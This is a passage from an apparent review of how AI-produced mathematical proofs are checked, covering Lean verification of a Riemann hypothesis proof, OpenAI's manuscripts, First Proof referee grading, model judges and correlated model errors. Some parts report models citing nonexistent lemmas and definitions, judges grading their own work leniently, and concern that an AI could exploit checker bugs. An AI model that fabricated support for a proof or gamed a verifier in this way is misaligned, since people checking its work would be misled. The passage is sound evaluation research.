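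That evidence is reasonable, but it rules out some errors better than others. If the code defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, so nobody could prove it. But if a definition were too broad, the list would cover extra groups, and the theorem would be weaker than intended but still provable.

Independent formalizations can reveal such differences. Suppose two mathematicians translate Fermat's Last Theorem without seeing each other's work, and only one remembers to exclude 0. Someone can then try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. The version that allows 0 implies the correct one, because it covers more cases. The reverse proof fails at a case involving 0, which points to the missing hypothesis. If both proofs succeed, the two versions are equivalent, and any mistake in the statement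 would have to come from an error both mathematicians made or a definition they both used.

Even when a formal statement is correct, its proof can also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is proved, but the Lean code does not check the paper's argument.

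People sometimes disagree about whether a formal statement answers the original question. OpenAI's model also produced a Lean proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean code matched the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

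The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes this type of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. His objection concerns whether the theorem is strong enough to count as the existence part of the prize problem, not whether the proof is valid, so running the kernel again cannot resolve it.

### How the community certified the Riemann hypothesis proof

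On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any person to check.

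The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certification follows four questions that Xena published nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid or depends on a flaw in Lean.

The statement was the easiest part to check because Alpöge did not have to write it. It was already in Mathlib, where it takes up one line: for every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or *s* is 1. The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which were already known to be zeros. The exception for 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

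The line depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so that definition has to be right as well. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced the formal statement, more than a year before the proof existed. The project also developed the theory of the zeta function and related functions, and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. Definitions are less likely to contain a mistake when they have been used to prove known theorems. Experts in Lean and number theory also reviewed the statement.

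Compiling the code took more effort. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, but his computer ran out of memory compiling it, and he declined to comment on the result until he could compile it. Anthropic eventually lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file.

To check that the code proves the right statement, the community wrote a short file that contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, both found that this statement was identical to the one in Alpöge's theorem, so people could read the short file instead of 17 million lines to find out what was proved.

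That left the validity of the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of his checks at MIT on the day of the release. By 22:05 UTC it showed these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
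| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| nanoda, on the full exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the full exported proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file |
| Lean's kernel, on the full exported proof | Still running |
| Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron | No verdict |

The older programs stopped because they did not support one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed after he raised it. A harness that recorded every unsuccessful run as a rejection would have reported several for a correct proof.

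Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same family of models that helped find the proof. The verdict came from the checkers, which are ordinary programs, so it did not depend on the model's opinion. Sutherland published the files, the commands and a digital fingerprint of each export so that anyone could repeat the checks. By the time of the certification, Lean's official kernel, con-ron and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages had also accepted the exported proof.

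Using so many checkers was a sensible precaution because kernels do have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few serious bugs for many years, then several in a short period in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. Mereja reports that one of these bugs briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, but Breitner had not seen any system try this without being asked.

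Breitner wrote con-leche in response to these bugs. Independent checkers help only if they do not share a bug, and they would all fail if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. This guarantee covers both mistakes in the software and flaws in Lean's logic.

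Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. A mistake in the statement would be a separate problem, but here the statement is short, public and older than the proof. The hypothesis is proved, but mathematicians still have to work out what the new ideas in the proof are, since the checkers confirm the steps without explaining them.

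### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI had published a very different collection, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of mathematical results. By Xena's count, about 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later.

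A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification.

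None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that formal checking works. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have started in one of them, even if Lean made no difference. A stronger argument is that once Lean's kernel has checked a complete proof, a sign error cannot remain in any step the conclusion depends on. Every result that builds on a faulty step fails to compile until someone repairs that step.

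A manuscript's Lean code also may not cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the collection with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. A harness that recorded only whether the code compiled would wrongly list the conjecture as verified. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result; it described the code only as accompanying the manuscripts.

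Anyone can check the rest with the tests that the Riemann proof later passed. As of November 12, people had not yet run these tests systematically on many of the manuscripts, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. Checking this collection requires someone to compare hundreds of formal statements with the claims in the manuscripts, whereas the Riemann proof was a single result that attracted dozens of volunteers within a day.

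Reading the manuscripts is slow too. Buzzard went through 30 in number theory, his own field, and considered seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal verification in Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Mathematicians could then have started with proofs a computer had already checked, and spent their time on whether the statements were right and the results interesting.

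## Grading by expert referees and model judges

More than half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came without Lean code, so someone has to read their proofs to check them. A project called First Proof uses this kind of reading to compare AI systems. Each system receives the same ten research problems with no published solutions, and mathematicians in the relevant fields judge the answers. First Proof ran three rounds, or batches, in 2026 and changed its methods each time.

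### A first batch without grades

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had never shared them online or in talks, so no system could find them by searching. They released their solutions on February 13, after companies and the public had had a week to try the questions.

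The authors wrote that the list was not yet a benchmark, partly because they had set no formal grading scheme. A question can have several valid proofs, so an expert has to judge each answer. Entrants also ran their own systems, and nobody checked how much human help the systems received.

The reported scores therefore measure different things. Tamara Kolda, one of the authors, says in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the team's own tests of two AI systems produced solutions to two of the ten problems. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* counts six or more, but that figure pools all the entrants, and it was hard to tell how much some of them had guided their systems.

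Some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI shared an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one of these attempts first seemed likely to be correct but was reassessed after criticism from experts and the wider community. One reason for the difficulty, Abouzaid says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, is that the models make mistakes that no person who understood the terminology would make. A referee therefore can't safely assume that a model that writes fluently about a subject knows the basics, as they usually could with a human author.

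### Blind refereeing in the second batch

For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved in at most eight unpublished pages, and another expert checked each solution.
2. The contributors tried their problems on several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organizers chose.
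3. The organizers ran each system once on all ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.
4. They replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each submission to two or three referees from the relevant field.
5. An editorial board read the reports and made one decision on each submission.

Referees chose among four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant they had only stylistic complaints. "Minor revisions" covered a few errors that an author could easily correct, while "major revisions" meant the proof had a flaw that would take significant work to fix. They rejected a submission if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. The first two grades counted as passes.

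OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, both made many calls to the same OpenAI model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because OpenAI's service kept failing, which left 39 submissions. The editors' decisions add up as follows:

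| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on the same five, although the harness cost 41 times as much to run. ProofCouncil did better than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on two problems and worse on none of the nine that both answered. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model, but two problems from a single run are weak evidence. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, there would be a 50% chance that the same system did better on both.

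Momus's result is weak evidence about its design. Its developers found signs that at least four calls had gone wrong because of a timeout or similar fault. The problem selection also put it at a disadvantage, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Momus used, was one of the models that had to fail a problem before the organizers would include it. GPT-5.5 Pro, which the other three systems relied on, was not part of that screening because its provider did not offer it under the required privacy terms.

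### What the referees caught

Problem 3 is the easiest to follow. Some weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability *p*. The problem asks for which values of *p* the included weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. With three weights of 1/3 and *p* = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are included. This happens 35.2% of the time, which is less than 40%, so 0.4 fails. The mathematicians who contributed the problem suspect that every value up to 1/3 works, but they had proved it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Proving the rest may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

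UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both claimed to cover the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers, but the referees did not find them there and constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's. ProofCouncil claimed less, proving that the condition holds for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on, and that it fails for every other value between 1/3 and 1. All three referees passed this proof. The editors rejected the submission from Momus, which proved only the first of these families and falsely claimed that no other positive value works, although 2/7 does.

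Grading against an answer key containing the suspected range would have nearly reversed the result. The two submissions with unsupported proofs would have passed because they reached the expected conclusion, while ProofCouncil's, which stated only what it could prove, would have failed.

Several other submissions failed because of a faulty citation. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, the same system cited a result as if it held for every starting point, although it is guaranteed only for almost every one. Handling the remaining points was the main difficulty of the problem, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. On another problem, Momus invented a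 definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

Referees can also recognize a correct proof that is very different from the reference solution. ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes with a new approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

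### How far the referees agreed

The editors' summaries describe two clear splits between referees. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, one referee wanted minor revisions and the other considered it flawless, so it passed either way. The split over problem 8 was harder to settle. The proof depended on a "fact" that ProofCouncil attributed to the literature, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

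That submission is unverified, as this reference uses the term, because nobody showed the claim to be false. Momus's answer to problem 1 is refuted, because it tried to prove a false statement. Both received the grade "reject", so readers have to check the reports to learn whether a rejected submission was unverified or refuted.

The referees' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. They met in one place over two days and could ask one another mathematical questions, although they were instructed to make their own judgments. Some also read several submissions on the same problem. This helps them apply one standard to all the systems, but a referee who misunderstands the problem may then misjudge every submission. The referees were also not fully anonymous. The editors remark that one can be identified from a complaint that a submission failed to cite the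 referee's own paper.

Nobody has measured how often these referees accept a wrong proof. Measuring it would require giving the same submissions to a second panel that had not seen the first panel's reports, or planting known errors in some of the proofs. Even without an error rate, an experienced referee's approval is much better evidence that a proof is correct than the fact that it looks plausible.

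### What counts as a minor gap

Almost every written proof leaves out some steps, so a referee must decide which omissions matter. Some of the First Proof referees asked where the line between minor and major revisions lay. The organizers told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing the problem. If the referee was confident enough in the fix not to need to review it, the revision was minor. Otherwise it was major, and the submission failed.

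This rule depends on how hard the repair is, not on whether the theorem is true, so the unsupported claim in problem 8 was fatal even though the referees expected it to be true. Applying the rule also depends on who is reading, because a specialist may see an immediate fix where someone from a neighboring field sees a serious gap.

The same referee reports could support a claim that AI solved three, seven or nine of the ten problems, depending on which submissions count as solutions. If only flawless submissions counted, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would tie at two, UCLA's harness would have one, and the systems together would have solved three problems instead of seven. If submissions that needed major revisions also counted, the scores would be seven, six, six and one, and the systems together would have solved nine problems.

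The strictest version would also mix different complaints, since many submissions fell short of flawless because of missing citations rather than mathematical errors. On problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted a recent paper, partly line by line, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author for this, but under First Proof's rules a correct and comprehensible proof had to be graded at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. For the third batch, the organizers asked referees to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

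*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a different standard to the same problems. It tested a newer harness, Ansatz, on the second batch and recorded a pass on all ten. One pass was for a partial answer to problem 3, which the paper's criterion allowed. The other nine were for answers that the harness's own model verifier accepted, including one to the geometry problem on which the June referees had found no substantial progress by any system. The paper says that these outcomes differ from expert validation. Because Ansatz's ten passes and ProofCouncil's six were decided by different checkers, the gap between them can't be attributed to the systems alone.

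### The third batch and its penalty for wrong proofs

The June grading did not penalize wrong proofs, so there was no reason to leave a problem blank. But wrong proofs took up the referees' time. They had to write two or three reports for each of 39 submissions, or between 78 and 117 in total, and the editors rejected 19 of the submissions. First Proof (2026) explains that the third batch, in October, used negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one.

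Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank, and a submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Suppose for simplicity that a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *w* points. A system that thinks its proof has a probability *q* of being correct expects to gain

*q* − (1 − *q*)*w*

by submitting it, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With no penalty, any chance of success is worth taking. With a penalty of a full point, the system should submit only proofs that it considers more likely right than wrong.

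The organizers ran five systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. As in June, each system had one attempt and 24 hours, and two or three referees read each submission without knowing which system had written it. Jiang and colleagues give the number of correct answers from the official report, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system. The last column shows the total if every correct proof earned 1 point and every other submission lost 1. The actual scores are averages that can fall anywhere on the scale.

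| System | Main models | Correct | Not correct | Blank | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One model, one prompt | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean ranks above Siege, Anthropic's harness, if only correct answers count, but below it in the simplified total. If each wrong proof loses *w* points, MerLean's total is 4 − 6*w* and Siege's is 3 − 2*w*, so Siege ranks higher when *w* is more than a quarter. A mathematician who has to check everything a system produces might reasonably prefer Siege, which was right in three of the five proofs it submitted, to MerLean, which was right in four of ten. Someone who can check proofs with little effort would prefer MerLean.

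The penalty works only if a system can detect when its answer is probably wrong. Siege was the only system to leave any problems blank. Humanize, whose base model anyone can download, submitted ten proofs with major errors at a cost of about $2,000. It either failed to detect that they were probably wrong or submitted them anyway. The rule may also discourage useful partial work. ProofCouncil's failed answer to the geometry problem in June was openly incomplete, but the referees thought its first half went beyond the existing literature.

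GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right for $36, and ProofCouncil got nine right for $1,888. MerLean also used Astra but got only four right, so adding a harness to a model does not necessarily improve its results. However, the conditions were not fully equal, because these three systems had web search turned on and Siege and Humanize did not.

The solutions were weaker in writing and citations than in correctness, a gap that a single combined grade would have hidden. The referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition.

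First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. The OpenAI model did improve by two, from five to seven. ProofCouncil passed six problems in June, which would make its gain three, unless First Proof also credits it with the problem on which OpenAI's service failed. The editors had written that ProofCouncil would plausibly have received a flawless grade on that problem. The gains do not come from the models alone, because the batches used different problems and scoring rules.

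### Using a model judge as a filter

Thirty mathematicians can read 39 submissions in a few days, but not the thousands of attempts that a company can generate on open problems. A model judge can read the attempts first and send the experts only those in which it finds no serious error. The judge needs to remove many wrong proofs without discarding many correct ones, but it doesn't need to be reliable enough to certify a proof, because the experts still decide which proofs are right.

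OSVerify, a system from October 2026, uses one component to propose possible errors in a proof and another to check whether each error is real and whether it is fatal. The first component can then propose doubtful errors without causing a rejection every time it misreads a line or finds a typo. A threshold controls how strong the evidence of a fatal error must be before the system rejects a proof. The operator can set this threshold using proofs that experts have already graded, so that the system rejects no more than, say, 5% of the valid ones.

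The saving depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the share of candidate proofs that are valid.
- TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid proofs that the judge rejects. It equals one minus the false acceptance rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is another name for the false rejection rate.

Out of *N* candidates, *pN* are valid, and the judge keeps *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. It also lets through (1 − *p*)*N*(1 − TNR) invalid proofs. The experts have to read both groups. Dividing the total by the number of valid proofs kept gives the review cost, the number of candidates that experts read for each valid proof they receive:

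1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are valid. Without a filter, experts read 20 candidates for every valid one. The table shows what happens with two judges that both lose 5% of the valid proofs:

| Judge | Valid proofs kept | Invalid proofs kept | Candidates read per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 20 |
| TNR of 0.359 | 47.5 | 609 | 13.8 |
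| TNR of 0.580 | 47.5 | 399 | 9.4 |

The better judge still accepts 42% of the invalid proofs, far too many for it to give the final verdict. Using it as a filter cuts the number of proofs the experts have to read from 1,000 to about 447, though only about one in ten of those is valid.

A judge can have a low review cost and still reject many valid proofs. For example, a strict judge that rejected 95% of the invalid proofs and half of the valid ones would have a review cost of only 2.9, but it would lose 25 of the 50 valid proofs. The formula measures only the amount of reading and leaves out the lost theorems. The operator should therefore first fix an acceptable loss of valid proofs and then compare how many invalid ones each judge removes.

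The filter saves less reading when many candidates are valid. In First Proof's second batch, 17 of 39 submissions passed. If the better judge in the table had performed equally well on them, the referees would have read about 25 submissions instead of 39, and the filter would have rejected about one of the 17 that passed. In a comparison of four systems, that one rejection could change the ranking, and the organizers would have saved only a day or so of reading. For unselected attempts at open problems, of which perhaps one in 20 is right, the filter would save much more reading for each correct attempt it rejected.

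The formula also treats every proof as taking the same time to read. Proofs that pass the filter probably have subtler errors than those it removes, so the filter is likely to cut reading hours by a smaller fraction than it cuts the number of proofs.

### Errors that are real but not fatal

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, run with leading models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems in mathematics. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

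A judge could correctly reject all eleven preprints if told to reject any proof that contains a real error, or correctly accept all eleven if told to reject only those whose main conclusion could not be repaired. First Proof's rule falls between these two, since a preprint would pass only if a competent mathematician's repair needed no further review. Two model judges, or a model judge and a human panel, therefore need the same definition of a fatal gap before their verdicts can be compared.

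*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a manuscript by Q. Tang, who used AI to prove a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the argument. A repaired proof needs a full new review because the repair can introduce an error and the first review may have stopped at the most obvious one.

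These cases are good evidence that OSVerify can find errors that strong models miss when given ordinary prompts. They cannot establish its false rejection rate, because they do not include a set of proofs that experts already knew to be valid.

### How reliable model judges are

Giving a model judge a reference proof can lead it to treat a difference as a mistake. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge compared AI-written proofs with human proofs of the same propositions. Two of the propositions concerned only square numbers, but the human proofs also covered cubes, so the judge marked the AI's proofs as missing a case. Two experts overturned those verdicts because the AI had proved exactly what was stated. The experts confirmed 26 other errors across three runs, so the judge was still useful. Coding tests have the same fault when they require one developer's implementation.

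A judge also tends to be lenient toward work that it has just produced. Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing who reviewed the intermediate results in Ansatz. Normally a separate verifier starts fresh and reads each one. In the altered version, the agents that had written the results reviewed their own work under the same instructions and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier later reviewed 206 of the results they had accepted and rejected 20.

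The two rates are 0.4% and 9.7%, although the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did both reviews. The gap measures leniency only roughly, because the researchers did not choose the 206 at random and the fresh verifier may have rejected some sound results. But one of the seven problems that the altered version had apparently solved failed the second review. A harness that lets a system certify its own proof will probably give it too much credit, and the effect may differ between systems.

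Using a different model as the judge reduces this problem but does not remove it. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) asked AI systems to work on 82 unsolved questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, and had several models evaluate the results. OpenAI's Astra had the highest solve rate under every evaluator. Astra's lead is therefore less likely to come from one evaluator's quirks, but the evaluators may share errors, and we cannot tell how often they do from their agreement alone.

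Checking the models' verdicts requires human grades for the same submissions. *OpenProblemBench* recommends that experts grade a sample without seeing those verdicts. It also recommends that the sample include problems that every evaluator called solved, problems that none did, and problems on which they disagreed.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) provides data of this kind from another mathematics contest. For each submission, it lists the human evaluation beside those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with and without a review pipeline around the model. Comparing the two versions can show whether the pipeline brings a model's grades closer to the human ones or only makes the model stricter.

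Some model grading checks only the stated result, not the proof. When Jiang and colleagues ran Ansatz on First Proof's third batch, they counted nine problems as solved, one of them only after they had lifted the time limit. A second model checked whether Ansatz's stated results agreed with the published answers and the referees' summaries. This check can catch a wrong answer or a weaker theorem, but it would miss the errors that made UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro fail problem 3 in June, where the conclusion was probably right but the proof was not.

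## What agreement among submissions shows

A harness with no reliable answer key and no referee can still compare the submissions with one another. People tend to trust an answer that several systems give, and how much they should trust it depends mostly on whether the systems make mistakes independently.

### How much a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose three submissions answer a four-option question, each with an 80% chance of being right. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options.

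- All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.
- All three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The second and third both match the first in one case out of nine, so all three give the same wrong answer with probability 0.008/9 ≈ 0.0009.

A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.512/(0.512 + 0.0009), or about 99.8%.

Now suppose all three share a misconception on 10% of questions and pick the same wrong option there. To keep 80% accuracy, each must be right on 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 of the other questions, where errors are still independent.

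- All three are right with probability 0.9 × (8/9)³ ≈ 0.632.
- All three give the same wrong answer with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³/9 ≈ 0.1001.

A unanimous answer is now right with probability 0.632/(0.632 + 0.1001), or about 86%. Each system still scores 80%, so their scores don't reflect the change. The systems also agree more often than before, which could easily make them look more reliable.

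| | Independent errors | Shared misconception on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 73% |
| The answer is right when all three agree | 99.8% | 86% |
| At least two of three are right | 90% | 87% |
| At least six of eleven are right | 99% | 90% |
| The answer is right when all eleven agree | Almost 100% | 71% |

Adding submissions helps much less when they share a misconception. A majority vote can never be right on more than 90% of the questions, however many systems take part. Unanimous answers even become less trustworthy as the group grows, because one careless slip prevents unanimity on a correct answer, while the misconception leads all eleven systems to the same wrong one.

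### How often systems make the same mistake

Real systems are often closer to the second case. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers across questions lowered the rate to 26–27%.

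Wrong keys probably account for part of that gap. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the harness counts them as making the same mistake. On 134 of the questions, every readable answer was the same option, but the key listed a different one. Degtiarev and colleagues treat these only as candidates for human review, because agreement alone doesn't establish whether the models or the key is wrong.

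Model judges make shared errors too. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen grade 996 short science answers. Each model contradicted the official right-or-wrong label on 15% to 17% of them. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 4 answers, but they were wrong together on 89. All three models agreed on 841 answers, and 752 of those grades (89%) matched the label. If the errors had been independent, about 99% would have matched. Some of the shared errors may have come from the scoring guide and pass mark, which were the same for all three models.

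Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee independence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which compared models that judge factual claims, a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Measuring how often two systems fail together on questions with known answers is safer than inferring it from their names.

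Models can make the same mistake because they learned from the same faulty text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a test of five models on 59 questions whose answers had changed when an official document was corrected. All five gave the corrected answer on six questions and the erroneous one on three. One of the three concerned a European Union regulation on plastics that touch food. Every model answered that a certain test was optional, as the first published text said, but the correction makes it mandatory. Because the questions target known errors, the three wrong answers out of nine unanimous ones don't show how often five models are wrong together in general.

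Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a habit, such as hedging, rather than a false belief. Researchers at HSE University in St. Petersburg asked ten models whether 108 health claims were true, false or disputed. According to Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, the three strongest models agreed on 90 claims, and 28 of those verdicts (31%) contradicted the medical experts. In 26 of the 28, the models called a claim disputed when the experts considered it true or false. For example, the experts marked the claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar as false, but the models called it disputed because someone might add sugar or honey.

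Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* reports that a vote among three models was right 67.6% of the time, about as often as one stable model. When models committed to "true" or "false", they were right 87–96% of the time. Adding a fourth cautious model to the vote would probably not have helped, but asking the models to choose "true" or "false" might have.

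Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, a panel of models answered 169 questions. The median share of models giving the most common answer was 88% when that answer was right and 56% when it was wrong. Giving every model the same retrieved evidence increased agreement, raising those shares to 97% and 59%, but the number of questions the panel got right fell slightly, from 153 to 149.

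### Challenging a unanimous answer

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied agreement in its weakest form, among eight answers sampled from one small model, Qwen3-8B. They measured how often all eight agreed at the first attempt on four sets of medical questions, and how often the unanimous answer was wrong:

| Question set | All eight agreed | Wrong when all eight agreed |
|---|---|---|
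| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Eight samples from one model can reveal that it is unsure, but not that it makes the same mistake every time. Rewording the task does not solve this. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested models on the same questions eight times with the options in different orders. Two versions of a model called Jev chose the same answer all eight times on nearly 60% of questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong.

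Wang and colleagues therefore tried to argue the model out of its unanimous answers:

1. The model writes search queries for evidence that would support another option or contradict its answer.
2. A search system retrieves medical documents that match the queries.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in front of it, under an instruction that allows it to change its answer but does not require it to.
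4. The harness records how many of the eight still give the original answer. If the majority no longer does, the consensus has flipped.

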